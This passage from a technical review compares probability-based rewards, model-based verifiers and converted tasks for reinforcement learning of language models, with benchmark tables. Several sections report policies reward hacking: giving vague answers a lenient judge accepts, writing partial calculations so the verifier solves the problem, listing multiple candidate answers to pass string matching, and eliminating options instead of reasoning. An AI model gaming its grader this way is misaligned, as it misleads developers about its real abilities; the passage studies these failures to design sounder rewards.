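The model-based verifier beats the rule-based one in every field. The soft reward adds 3.9 points across the college subjects but nothing in mathematics, where the verifier probably assigns high probability to nearly every verdict. The gain in the college subjects depends on the algorithm. It shrinks to 1.9 points with RLOO, which compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt, and disappears with REINFORCE++.

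The rule is a weak baseline because it checks whether the response contains the reference answer word for word, and the mathematics references in the test set average between 34 and 54 words. As the training set grew from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, accuracy on the college exams fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with the rule but rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the 7B verifier. The rule plausibly did worse with more data because a policy can satisfy a string search by mentioning several candidate answers.

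A bigger problem is that the test scores came from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the model that the 7B verifier had learned to imitate. Wrong answers that both models accept raise the policy's reward and its test score, and the policy trained with the rule didn't have this advantage. The grader's agreement with GPT-4o makes this less worrying, but those two models could also make the same mistakes. The verifier is very likely better than this rule, but by how much is uncertain.

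### Three rewards based on probability

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, introduced VeriFree. For a prompt $x$, a chain of thought $c$ and a reference answer $a^*$, its reward is the probability of the whole reference answer:

$$r_{\text{VeriFree}}=\pi_\theta(a^*|x,c)$$

This is JEPO's single-chain reward without the logarithm. The update is

$$r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(c|x)\;+\;r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^*|x,c)$$

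In the first term, the algorithm also subtracts the mean reward of the prompt's other rollouts from $r$. Without this subtraction, final accuracy was more than 3% lower. VeriFree weights the second, supervised term by the reward, whereas JEPO's single-chain version gives that term the same weight after every chain.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chain of reasoning that concludes there are 7 apples when the reference answer is 6. JEPO still trains the model to write "6" after that reasoning, while VeriFree hardly does, because "6" is improbable at that point. When the team trained a model with JEPO on their general question set, the model's reasoning shrank to almost nothing and it performed worse than before training.

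VeriFree also has to split the text precisely between the reasoning and the answer. The tokenizer can merge the last bracket of the tag that opens the answer with the characters after it, so the inserted reference answer might start with different tokens from those the model would have produced. Zhou and colleagues cut the text just before that bracket, and training was unstable when they did not.

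The training questions came from WebInstruct, a collection taken from web pages, and all had answers of fewer than seven tokens. About 61,000 remained after a 72-billion-parameter model removed low-quality items.

RLPR was designed to do without the length limit. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, average the probabilities of the answer's tokens instead of multiplying them:

$$r_{\text{RLPR}}=\frac{1}{|a^*|}\sum_{t=1}^{|a^*|}\pi_\theta(a^*_t|x,c,a^*_{<t})$$

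Here $|a^*|$ is the number of tokens in the reference answer, and $a^*_{<t}$ is the tokens before position $t$. Suppose the three tokens of an answer have probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 after one chain, and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 after another. The products are 0.0063 and 0.0315, so one unlikely token, which might only be an unusual synonym, causes a fivefold difference. The means are 0.537 and 0.550.

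Like Wang and colleagues in *Native Reasoning Models*, Yu and colleagues reward only the improvement over the score without reasoning. They subtract $r'$, the mean probability without a reasoning chain, from $r$ and clip the result to between 0 and 1. Removing this step lowered accuracy by 2.7 points on TheoremQA, which contains science problems that require theorems, and by 2.4 points on Minerva, which contains mathematics problems. Because $r'$ is the same for every rollout in a group, an algorithm that compares rollouts within the group would cancel the subtraction but not the clipping.

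RLPR also needs a different filter for uninformative prompts, because probability rewards within a group are rarely all 0 or all 1. It drops a prompt when the standard deviation of its rewards is below a threshold that follows the recent average. Without this filter, TheoremQA accuracy fell by 2.9 points. Unlike VeriFree, RLPR has no separate supervised term for the reference answer.

The third method is NOVER, which Liu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *NOVER*, presented at the language-processing conference EMNLP. It scores a chain by a modified perplexity of the reference answer, where lower is better:

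$$P=\exp\left(-\frac{\log\pi(a^*|x,c)}{|a^*|\,(1+\log|c|)}\right)$$

Dividing by $|a^*|$ puts long and short answers on the same scale. The factor $1+\log|c|$, where $|c|$ is the number of reasoning tokens, favours longer chains. It is about 4.0 for 20 tokens and 6.3 for 200, so the longer chain can score higher even if the reference answer's log-probability is 1.5 times as negative.

NOVER then replaces the perplexities with ranks. For tasks with objectively correct answers, the best rollout in a group gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. For open-ended tasks with eight rollouts, the rewards run from 1 for the best down to 1/8 for the worst. NOVER also adds an "efficiency" reward equal to the share of other rollouts with both longer reasoning and higher perplexity. A response in the wrong format gets none of these rewards.

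Ranking guarantees a training signal for every prompt, even when all the chains are useless. Leaving the efficiency term aside, if NOVER rewards only the best of eight rollouts, the advantages are the same as when a verifier accepts one rollout out of eight. RLPR would probably discard a group of uniformly useless chains, because its rewards would hardly vary.

The method computes perplexity with a copy of the policy. Every 100 steps, the copy's weights move a tenth of the way towards the policy's current weights. When Liu and colleagues used only the ranking and format rewards, the reasoning either grew into long, garbled text or shrank to a keyword such as the name of the academic subject. They report that the complete method was stable for more than 200,000 steps.

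### Results against a trained verifier

For their 2025 General Reasoner project, Ma and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier on judgments from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, then used it to train a model. Zhou and colleagues compared VeriFree with that verifier. Yu and colleagues tested the General Reasoner model, RLPR and their own reproduction of VeriFree.

The benchmarks are multiple-choice. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions from many subjects, SuperGPQA has about 26,000 at graduate level, and GPQA-Diamond has 198 difficult science questions. The first nine rows come from Zhou and colleagues and the last two from Yu and colleagues, who did not use SuperGPQA. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

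| Starting model | Benchmark | Before training | Trained verifier | VeriFree | RLPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | MMLU-Pro | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 | – |
| Qwen3-1.7B | SuperGPQA | 17.4 | 24.5 | 24.8 | – |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GPQA-Diamond | 17.7 | 36.4 | 30.3 | – |
| Qwen3-4B | MMLU-Pro | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 | – |
| Qwen3-4B | SuperGPQA | 24.7 | 34.3 | 35.1 | – |
| Qwen3-4B | GPQA-Diamond | 24.7 | 44.4 | 42.4 | – |
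| Qwen3-8B | MMLU-Pro | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | SuperGPQA | 31.0 | 37.1 | 38.0 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | GPQA-Diamond | 38.9 | 43.9 | 44.4 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU-Pro | 45.3 | 55.4 | 53.8 | 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA-Diamond | 32.4 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 37.6 |

On the two large benchmarks, VeriFree matches verifier-based training when the smallest model is used and leads by 0.5 to 1.3 points with the larger ones. The 1.3-point lead is unlikely to be due to chance in which questions were chosen, but another training run might give a different gap.

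GPQA-Diamond is too small to separate the methods, since its standard error is about 3.5 points at 40% accuracy. In a second set of results for the 8-billion-parameter models, under what appear to be the same settings, Zhou and colleagues report 48.5% for VeriFree and 40.9% for the verifier-based method. Each method scored higher in three of their six sampling settings.

RLPR's lead of 0.6 points over General Reasoner on MMLU-Pro is also negligible, because Yu and colleagues tested on a sample of 1,000 questions. The model scored 55.1% when they trained it with an ordinary rule-based verifier. The methods differ more on TheoremQA, where RLPR scored 55.4%, the rule-based verifier 52.2%, General Reasoner 52.1% and VeriFree 47.6%. General Reasoner had its own training settings, so comparing it with RLPR does not isolate the effect of the reward.

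Multiple-choice tests are also a poor measure of how well a model writes free-form answers, which are the main reason for using these rewards. A model that picks the right letter may still write a vague or incomplete answer when it has no options to choose from.

To test the rewards more directly, Yu and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt, had people mark them, and kept 50 mathematics prompts and 50 general ones that had both correct and incorrect responses. They then measured each reward's AUC, the chance that it scores a correct response above an incorrect one, with ties counting as half. On general prompts, the rule scored 0.61 and the General Reasoner verifier 0.69. RLPR's reward did at least 20% better than the verifier, even when a model with half a billion parameters supplied the probabilities.

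For a verifier that only accepts or rejects, AUC equals $(1+J)/2$, where $J$ is the learning-signal factor from Gupta and Joshi. The rule's $J$ on general prompts is therefore about 0.22, and the verifier's is about 0.38 if it gives only binary verdicts. Binary verdicts also produce many ties, which lower the AUC, so a soft reward like Su and colleagues' might have narrowed the gap. Despite this low $J$, General Reasoner nearly equalled RLPR on the multiple-choice benchmarks, so an inaccurate verifier can evidently still train a good model.

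NOVER's main evaluation includes no results on these three benchmarks, but Liu and colleagues compared it with model-based verifiers on WebInstruct. Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.6% when trained with NOVER, 30.0% with the General Reasoner verifier and 33.5% with supervised fine-tuning. When trained with Gemini 2.0 Flash as a lenient judge, it scored 3.8%, far below its 20.7% before training. The model had learned to give rough ideas instead of precise answers, and the judge accepted them. A stricter prompt for the judge raised the score to 21.6%.

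The policy exploited the General Reasoner verifier by writing the first steps of a calculation and a request to complete it. The verifier then solved the problem itself and marked the response correct. Su and colleagues' verifier is probably less vulnerable, since it receives only the last line and outputs a one-word judgement. The General Reasoner verifier worked well for Zhou and colleagues, perhaps because they also penalised wrong formats and answers whose length differed from the reference answer's.

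### When probability is a poor reward

VeriFree's reward multiplies the answer's token probabilities without taking the logarithm, so it is close to zero for long answers. VeriFree also does not divide its advantages by their standard deviation, so such small rewards barely change the weights. In Kwiatkowski and colleagues' experiments on proofs, VeriFree left one model's perplexity at its starting value, which fits this explanation.

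Yu and colleagues found a worse effect when they used a likelihood reward in RLPR without limiting answer length. TheoremQA accuracy fell to 33.5%, below the untrained model's 41.4%. Zhou and colleagues trained VeriFree on General Reasoner's data, which includes longer answers, and still got 63.2% on MMLU-Pro and 34.5% on SuperGPQA. These results may be compatible, because the model in VeriFree may learn only from the short answers, and the RLPR experiment differed from VeriFree in more than answer length.

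Averaging solves the numerical problem but can hide the part of the answer that matters. Suppose a 50-token medical answer contains one token that determines which drug to give. If faulty reasoning lowers that token's probability from 0.9 to 0.1, the mean falls by only 0.016. A chain that matches the reference's style could easily raise the mean by more than that through the other 49 tokens. The program also scores each token given the correct earlier tokens, so the rest of the sentence after the drug's name is easy to predict regardless of the reasoning.

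Averaged scores can still work on answers longer than a few words. For one dataset, Liu and colleagues removed every question whose reference answer was a number, a word or a single sentence. NOVER raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the remaining questions from 31.8% to 38.2%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 27.5%. Gemini 2.0 Flash graded the open-ended answers, so these figures also depend on a model's judgment.

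A different error can occur when an answer has many valid wordings. One of Zhou and colleagues' training questions asks which objects astronomers use the period-luminosity relation for. The model answered "Cepheid variables" and the reference was "cepheid variable stars". A good verifier would accept this, but a probability reward depends on how likely the model is to add "stars" and use a lower-case "c". If every chain in a group makes the alternative wordings equally likely, the ranking stays the same. But if a correct chain leads towards a wording the reference doesn't use, the reward can favour a worse chain that happens to use the reference's vocabulary.

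To measure this loss, Zhou and colleagues collected several equivalent correct answers for each problem in a mathematics training set and trained VeriFree on all of them. Accuracy rose only slightly. The loss is probably larger in the fields these methods are meant for, such as economics, where a one-sentence answer can be worded in many more ways than a mathematical answer usually can.

Probability rewards also do little when the policy never produces the right kind of answer. Liu and colleagues used NOVER to train a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about conversations. Some questions rested on false premises, such as asking what a person thought of a film that the others had discussed while that person was away. The model scored 23.4%, compared with 29.7% after supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can teach a refusal directly, but NOVER can only reinforce responses the model already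 gives. VeriFree's supervised term would probably help little here, because its weight is almost zero when the reference answer is so improbable.

The prompt template can also affect performance. Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with three templates and found that RLPR performed about equally well with all of them, but VeriFree lost 8 points by step 400 with the template from its own developers.

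### What each reward costs

A verifier takes up memory throughout training and must process every rollout. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone need about 3 gigabytes for a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, 14 for a 7-billion one and 144 for a 72-billion one. The largest of these doesn't fit on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. Creating Su and colleagues' small verifier also took a separate reinforcement learning run and 160,000 verdicts from the large judge.

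A probability reward needs one more forward pass of the policy, as in JEPO. Liu and colleagues report that this takes about 5% of training time. For each prompt, RLPR also needs a pass without the reasoning. NOVER's copy of the policy takes little memory because the team trained only added weights, about 0.4% of the total, and both versions share the rest.

The extra pass can need more arithmetic than a verifier. An 8-billion-parameter policy that rereads 1,000 tokens does roughly four times as much arithmetic as a 7-billion-parameter verifier that reads 300 tokens and outputs one word. A verifier that writes out an analysis first is much slower, because it has to generate the text token by token. The clearest advantages of the extra pass are therefore that it uses less memory and doesn't require building and running another model.

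### How accurate a verifier has to be

Cai and colleagues treat verifier errors as random noise with a fixed false acceptance rate $\rho^+$ and false rejection rate $\rho^-$. If both rates are known, a "backward" correction recovers the true reward on average. It replaces the verifier's reward $\tilde r$, which is 0 or 1, with

$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-\rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}$$

With $\rho^+=0.1$ and $\rho^-=0.2$, an accepted response gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. A correct response passes 80% of the time, so its average reward is $0.8\times1.29-0.2\times0.14=1$. A wrong response passes 10% of the time, so its average reward is 0.

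This correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, so it would leave GRPO's advantages unchanged. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected rewards directly in the update instead of the advantages.

Their "forward" correction requires only the false rejection rate. It gives accepted responses a weight of $\rho^-$ and rejected ones a weight of $\rho^--1$, which are +0.2 and −0.8 in the example. The average weight is $0.8\times0.2-0.2\times0.8=0$ for a correct response and $0.1\times0.2-0.9\times0.8=-0.7$ for a wrong one, so on average training only pushes down wrong responses. The expected update still has the same direction as under the true reward, because adding a constant to every reward does not change it. The forward correction also avoids the division by $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$ that makes the backward version unstable when the error rates are high.

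The team first added artificial errors at these rates while training on mathematics. Both corrections brought accuracy close to that of training with clean rewards. In a harder test, the false rejection rate was 5% for standard answer formats and 45% for risky ones such as decimals, while the false acceptance rate stayed at 20%. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 20.3% to 17.6% without correction, and rose to 31.2% with the backward version and 31.9% with the forward one. The fall is surprising because $J$ was at least 0.35 for every format, which should have slowed learning rather than reversed it. The corrected runs also computed their advantages differently, so the improvement may not come entirely from removing noise.

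The next test used the errors of a real rule-based verifier. To estimate $\rho^-$, the team sent a random sample of rejected responses to TinyV, the small language model that Xu and colleagues had trained to recheck rejections. They compared the forward correction with using TinyV's verdicts directly as rewards, and with a language model that judged every response. These are average accuracies on the same six benchmarks:

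| Starting model | Before training | Rule | Language-model judge | Rule, rejections rechecked | Rule, forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The language-model judge did worse than the rule with every model, and left Llama worse than before training. Using TinyV to recheck answers the rule had rejected also did worse than the rule alone in three cases out of four, although Xu and colleagues had found that it helped. This may be because TinyV sometimes accepts wrong answers, which the policy then learns to repeat. The forward correction uses TinyV only to estimate an overall rate, so a response that TinyV wrongly accepts is not individually rewarded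 for it.

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, asked whether a verifier's accuracy predicts how well it trains a model. They studied judges that apply rubrics to medical, legal and financial responses, so the results may not fully apply to verifiers with reference answers. They screened 52 models and used 12 of them as verifiers to train Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Three expensive models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, scored the trained models. The study also measured each verifier's agreement with these three models' verdicts, using an F1 score with a maximum of 1.

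A verifier's agreement with the expensive models was informative but did not reliably identify the best verifier. On the full medical evaluation, the 8-billion-parameter policy scored 0.46 after training with Grok 4.20 and 0.37 after training with GPT oss 20B, even though GPT oss 20B agreed more closely with the expensive models. Training with Gemma 4 26B, a cheap open model, gave 0.45. LFM2 24B had an F1 of only 0.54 on the hard medical tasks, and the smallest policy trained with it ended well below its starting score.

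This is partly because agreement counts errors that don't affect GRPO's advantages. If a judge overscores every response to a prompt by the same amount, many of its verdicts are wrong, but the advantages don't change. F1 also weights all criteria equally, unlike the reward.

On average across settings, policies trained with Gemma 4 26B scored 0.010 below those trained with the best verifier in each setting, and grading cost 98.8% less than with the expensive models' procedure. A cheaper selection rule cut the cost by 99.7%, but its policies scored 0.027 below the best. The team picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing its training results, so a developer choosing in advance might do worse. The team also never trained a policy with any of the three expensive judges, so the results don't establish that cheap verifiers train policies as good as those judges would.

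An average error rate doesn't show whether the policy can learn to cause the errors. Suppose a policy answers 30% of questions correctly. Verifier A accepts all correct answers and a random 10% of wrong ones. Verifier B accepts all correct answers and any response containing a certain phrase, which at first appears in 1% of responses. Initially B looks better, with $J=0.99$ against 0.90 for A. Under A, a correct answer is always more likely to pass than a wrong one, so training keeps favoring correct answers. Under B, a response with the phrase always passes, while one without it passes 30% of the time. Training therefore makes the phrase more common until every response contains it, and $J$ falls to 0.

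That is roughly what happened in the experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, where a verifier accepted responses containing "python", and in *NOVER*, where the lenient judge accepted vague answers. Such weaknesses are common in language-model judges. Cai and colleagues cite tests in which judges accepted between 35% and 66.8% of wrong answers that began by announcing step-by-step reasoning. Predictable false rejections are usually less dangerous, because the policy can learn to avoid the wording that the verifier rejects.

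Plesner and colleagues' results also suggest that the kind of error a judge makes matters. On the hard medical tasks, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an F1 of about 0.76 as judges. Training with Gemma as the judge produced one of the best policies, but training with Qwen3 8B left the policy, which had started as a copy of Qwen3 8B, below its starting score. The policy may have exploited the judge's errors, but the team did not establish which errors caused the failure.

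Cai and colleagues' corrections have not been shown to work against errors that a model can learn to exploit. They assume fixed error rates, and even the format-dependent test kept false acceptances at 20%. TinyV rechecks only rejected responses, so it would miss a growing number of wrong answers among the accepted ones. A developer could look for these by sending a sample of accepted responses to a stronger judge throughout training. At the price Plesner and colleagues recorded for Claude Opus 4.6, $133 per 1,000 medical tasks, auditing 1% of 96,000 rollouts would cost about $128.

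## Changing the task or the check so that a simple rule can score it

Developers can change the data so that a simple verifier works, instead of building a better one. *DAPO* does this on a small scale by rewriting problems so that every answer is an integer. The same approach can turn a textbook explanation into a multiple-choice question, or score a software repair by comparing two pieces of text. The check then takes little compute and needs no second model during training. However, the policy now trains on the converted task, which may not teach the skill the developer wants.

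### Hiding part of a text

Lu, Acuna and colleagues (2026), in *Golden Goose*, make multiple-choice questions from text that no program can score:

1. GPT-5, a model from OpenAI, reads a source text, such as a problem with its worked solution, and picks several consecutive steps that matter to the reasoning.
2. It replaces those steps with a gap. The removed steps become the reference answer.
3. It writes at least ten wrong alternatives, called distractors, in a similar style and of similar length.
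4. A program lists the removed steps among the distractors in random order, and the policy chooses the option that fills the gap.
5. The verifier checks whether the policy chose the right option.

Raw web pages need more preparation, so GPT-5 first extracts or summarises a useful passage of about 100 to 600 words, and returns nothing if the page has none. Some gaps are easy to fill from the surrounding text, so the team also drops questions that the policy gets right in all 16 attempts.

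Suppose the source text reads: "Hot water helps to open a jar with a tight metal lid. Metal expands more than glass when both warm by the same amount, so the lid loosens its grip on the neck. The lid then turns easily." GPT-5 might hide the second sentence and offer these options, shortened here to four:

- A. Glass expands more than metal when both warm by the same amount, so the neck pushes the lid upwards.
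- B. Metal expands more than glass when both warm by the same amount, so the lid loosens its grip on the neck.
- C. Metal shrinks as it warms, so the lid pulls away from the glass.
- D. Hot water softens the metal, so the lid bends when someone turns it.

A simple program can check whether the answer is "B", but it can't score a free-form explanation of the trick. However, the policy might choose B without having learned the hidden step. A policy that has learned only that metals expand when heated and that tap water doesn't soften steel can rule out C and D and then guess.

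Lu and colleagues saw this kind of elimination when they offered three options. Most of the mathematics questions were too easy for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which tended to look for flaws in the options instead of working out the missing steps. Nine options made elimination harder within the output limit, and the model then gave both right and wrong answers to over 70% of the questions in 16 attempts at each.

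A group with both correct and incorrect answers gives GRPO a training signal, but it doesn't prove that the policy is reasoning. A policy that guessed at random among nine options would get at least one of 16 attempts right with probability $1-(8/9)^{16}$, or 85%, and would almost never get all 16 right. So the 70% figure is weak evidence of the questions' quality.

Gupta and Joshi's formula quantifies the effect of guessing. If the policy picks at random among $k$ options whenever its reasoning fails, the false acceptance rate is $1/k$ and $J=1-1/k$, which is 0.67 for three options, 0.75 for four and 0.89 for nine. Random guessing therefore weakens the learning signal without changing its average direction. Elimination is a more serious problem because it works reliably, so training can reinforce it.

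Asking the policy to write the missing steps would prevent both shortcuts, but it would require a judge. It also worked badly. The 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on more than 83% of the mathematics questions, largely because it solved the whole problem instead of filling the gap.

### What the converted questions added

GooseReason-0.7M contains more than 700,000 questions built from three collections. AoPS-Instruct has about 600,000 problems and solutions from a mathematics forum, including many proofs. MegaScience has 650,000 questions and answers from university textbooks. rStar-Coder supplied programming problems without tests, since only 380,000 of the 1.66 million problems that were generated for it had them.

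Lu and colleagues first used the new questions on ProRL-1.5B-v2, a model already trained with more than 20,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. Only about a quarter of its 136,000 training prompts still produced mixed groups. After another 1,100 GPU-hours on those prompts alone, its scores rose by 0.63 points in mathematics, 0.95 in coding and 0.13 in science. With the new questions added, they rose by 2.71, 2.12 and 3.48 points.

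A stronger model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, stopped improving on the old prompts much sooner. The table gives its percentage scores before training, after 333 steps on the old prompts, and after further training with and without the new questions.

| Benchmark | Before training | After 333 steps | 156 more steps, old prompts | 270 more steps, new questions added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, six benchmarks | 68.21 | 71.65 | 70.36 | 73.83 |
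| Coding, six benchmarks | 42.63 | 53.46 | 53.89 | 55.70 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 60.26 | 64.39 | 62.87 | 66.79 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 72.36 | 76.11 | 76.24 | 76.39 |
| Reasoning Gym (puzzles) | 33.98 | 80.10 | 81.06 | 81.28 |

The run with the new questions had 114 more steps than the run without them. The extra steps probably don't explain the mathematics result, because scores on the old prompts were already falling. The paper also attributes an improvement in puzzle solving to the new questions, but the old prompts produced almost the same improvement.

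The gains in mathematics and coding are the best evidence that the skill transfers, because most of those benchmarks aren't multiple-choice. The science result is weaker evidence because GPQA-Diamond is small, and practice with its multiple-choice format may have helped.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the conversion, since any good set of new prompts might have helped a model that had stopped improving on its old ones. The team compared its 1.5-billion-parameter model with one trained on RLVE, a collection of program-generated problems, using a similar amount of computation. RLVE worked very well in mathematics but added only 0.62 points in science. No run used the same source texts with a different reward, such as JEPO or a model-based verifier.

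There is even less evidence for proofs. Choosing a missing step is easier than writing a proof, because the policy is given the argument on both sides of the gap and one of the options is correct. Lu and colleagues report no test of the policy's written proofs.

The conversion can also introduce errors. If GPT-5 writes a distractor that fits the gap, the verifier will reject a valid choice. If GPT-5 hides a part of a forum solution that contains a mistake, the mistake becomes the reference answer. The team judged questions from the three reasoning collections good enough to use without further filtering, but gave no error rate.

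Lu and colleagues then made about 180,000 cybersecurity questions, mostly from web pages. After 100 training steps, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average on three cybersecurity benchmarks rose from 74.55% to 78.99%. More than three-quarters of that gain came from CTI-MCQ, a multiple-choice test of knowledge about cyber threats, where the score rose from 63.44% to 73.79%. The other two scores rose by 2.27 and 0.70 points. The team did not test training on multiple-choice questions about an unrelated subject, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from practice at answering multiple-choice questions.

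### Answer templates and filters

Many questions outside mathematics already have short answers, so they need less conversion. *Nemotron-CrossThink* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2025) put such questions into multiple-choice and open-ended templates and scored the answers by exact string matching. A response earned a reward only if both its answer and format were correct.

| Source | Subject | Template | Questions |
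|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU training set | General | Multiple-choice | 99,842 |
| CrossThink-QA | General | Multiple-choice | 192,930 |
| Natural Reasoning | General | Open-ended | 100,000 |
| NuminaMath | Mathematics | Open-ended | 87,350 |
| CrossThink-Math | Mathematics | Open-ended | 100,000 |
| MATH | Mathematics | Open-ended | 8,523 |

The team generated the two CrossThink sets with language models. The CrossThink-QA questions that models had written from scratch had no reference answers, so the team used the most common of several DeepSeek-R1 answers to each question as a pseudo-label.

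A filter removed multiple-choice questions whose reference answer was not among the options, open-ended general questions with answers longer than ten words, and math problems with no answer. The team could turn multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones by deleting the options, but had to discard questions that made no sense without them, such as "Which of the following ways can we file taxes?"

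Because of the ten-word limit, this method mostly adds new subjects rather than new kinds of answer. For example, the filter keeps a law question with a one-word answer but removes one that needs a paragraph of legal argument.

Akter and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on several mixtures of general questions and mathematics problems, and tested it on seven benchmarks, two of them in mathematics. The model's average score was 44.75% before training. It reached 53.30% when trained on general questions only, 57.82% on mathematics only, and 58.12% on a mixture with about two general questions for every mathematics problem.

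The paper reports that the best mixture beat mathematics alone by 1.61 points, which matches the average gain over the five non-mathematics benchmarks. On the two mathematics benchmarks, training on mathematics alone was better by 3 points, so the mixture's average gain over all seven was only 0.30 points. The model trained on mixed data also used 28% fewer tokens in its correct responses.

Even the 1.61-point gain could be due to chance. Another mixture, which sampled each source in proportion to its size, was almost the same as the best one, with no source's share differing by more than 0.4 percentage points. Yet the model trained on it scored 55.66%, compared with 58.12% for the best mixture. Unless the runs differed in some way the paper doesn't describe, training on nearly identical data can produce averages about 2.5 points apart.

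This also makes the comparison of question formats hard to interpret. Converting all the multiple-choice questions to open-ended ones raised the average score from 55.66% to 56.87%, which the team attributes to less guessing. More than half of that gain came from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, where the score rose by five points, or two problems. Accuracy on SuperGPQA rose from 26.54% to 29.16%. That increase is less likely to be due to the choice of test questions, because SuperGPQA is far larger.

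A related experiment varied the answer format for multiple-choice questions. Requiring only the letter gave an average of 54.50%, compared with 53.30% when the policy also had to write out the option. Exact matching would reject "(A) the sky is generally blue most times" if the reference were "(A) Sky is blue", even though the choice is correct.

Training on multiple-choice questions can damage other skills. When Akter and colleagues trained only on MMLU questions, accuracy fell from 48.3% to 22.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and from 40% to 5% on AMC23. However, training only on the CrossThink-QA questions raised MATH-500 accuracy to 54.2%, so the format alone can't explain the damage. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a family of reasoning models from Nvidia, avoided the risk by excluding multiple-choice and true-or-false questions from mathematics training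 because their answers are easy to guess.

### Comparing a patch with the one developers merged

In software repair, the usual verifier runs a project's tests on the policy's patch, a set of edits to the code. This requires an environment with a working copy of the project and all its dependencies, which many projects lack. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that the burden of managing these environments had limited earlier training sets to around 10,000 tasks. The tests are also slow. *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning* (2025) measured an average of 50 seconds per task for running tests on a 64-core server, compared with at most one second for a model that judges patches by reading them.

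Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, used the patch that a project's developers had accepted as a reference answer. They gathered data from 4.6 million repositories on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and filtered 24 million accepted changes down to about 11 million. From these they selected bug fixes that were linked to a written report of the problem. The policy received the report and the full text of the relevant files, then wrote its edits. For a patch $p$ and the developers' patch $p^*$, the reward was

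$$r=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the response has the wrong format}\\ \operatorname{sim}(p,p^*) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A standard Python tool computes the similarity, which ranges from 0 to 1. It finds matching blocks of text and returns $2M/T$, where $M$ is the number of matching characters and $T$ is the total number of characters in both texts.

Suppose the developers fixed a bug by writing `if count > 0:`, where `count` is always a whole number. Writing `if count >= 1:` would do the same thing, while `if count > 1:` is wrong because it excludes the value 1. The similarity score is twice the number of shared characters divided by the total number of characters in both lines. The correct alternative shares 12 characters with the developers' line out of a total of 27, so it scores 24/27, or 0.89. The wrong line also shares 12, but the total is 26, so it scores 24/26, or 0.92. The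 wrong fix would therefore get the higher advantage in GRPO.

An exact-match reward would avoid that error but would reject both alternatives. When Wei and colleagues tried one, the average reward was still close to zero at the end of training because the policy almost never reproduced the developers' patch. Nearly every group would have had no learning signal. The similarity reward led to better repairs, evidently because textual overlap is some indication of whether the policy has found the right place and made roughly the right change.

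The team trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for 1,600 steps, with 16 rollouts for each of 32 problems per step. It then evaluated the model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues whose repairs must pass tests. When each model received the files that needed changing and wrote one repair, the trained model solved 34.8% of the issues, compared with 5.4% for the original model and 29.6% after supervised fine-tuning.

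Much of the improvement over the original model came from learning the format, since only 12.2% of that model's responses were correctly formatted. Comparing the reinforcement learning model with the fine-tuned model is more informative, because both formatted about 96% of their responses correctly. The reinforcement learning model solved 26 more of the 500 issues than the fine-tuned model did.

Wei and colleagues also report a score of 41.0%, the best at the time for a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. Training did not involve running code, but to get this score the system generated 500 patches per issue and ran up to 30 model-written tests to help choose one.

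The model also improved on tasks outside software repair. Its score on MATH rose from 63.2% to 73.7% when answers had to follow a strict format. With a lenient format, the original model already scored 70.9%, so most of that gain also came from formatting. On a benchmark where the model must find an input that makes a program produce a given output, accuracy rose from 60.5% to 71.6%.

### Textual similarity and running tests

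Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage solutions that work but look different from the reference solution. Their results show that a model can learn software repair from a similarity reward. They did not train a comparison model with tests as the reward, so the results don't show how much performance is lost by not running the code.

*CWM* (2025), a report on a coding model from Meta, combines hidden tests with a measure of similarity to the developers' patch. A patch that passes the tests gets a reward of 1, regardless of its similarity. A patch that fails gets 0 if its similarity exceeds 0.5, and −1 otherwise. The threshold avoids rewarding small differences between poor patches.

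This helps when every rollout fails the tests, because tests alone would give them all the same reward. Suppose two of eight failed patches are above the threshold. The mean reward is −0.75, so those two get an advantage of +0.75 and the other six get −0.25. (*CWM* doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and this example assumes rollouts of equal length.) The update may still reinforce a wrong repair, but a patch that passes always gets a higher reward than one that fails.

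Meta's team reports that this design showed benefits in early experiments but gives no figures. The design also needs tests for every task, so it makes fuller use of repositories that have tests but doesn't make the others usable.

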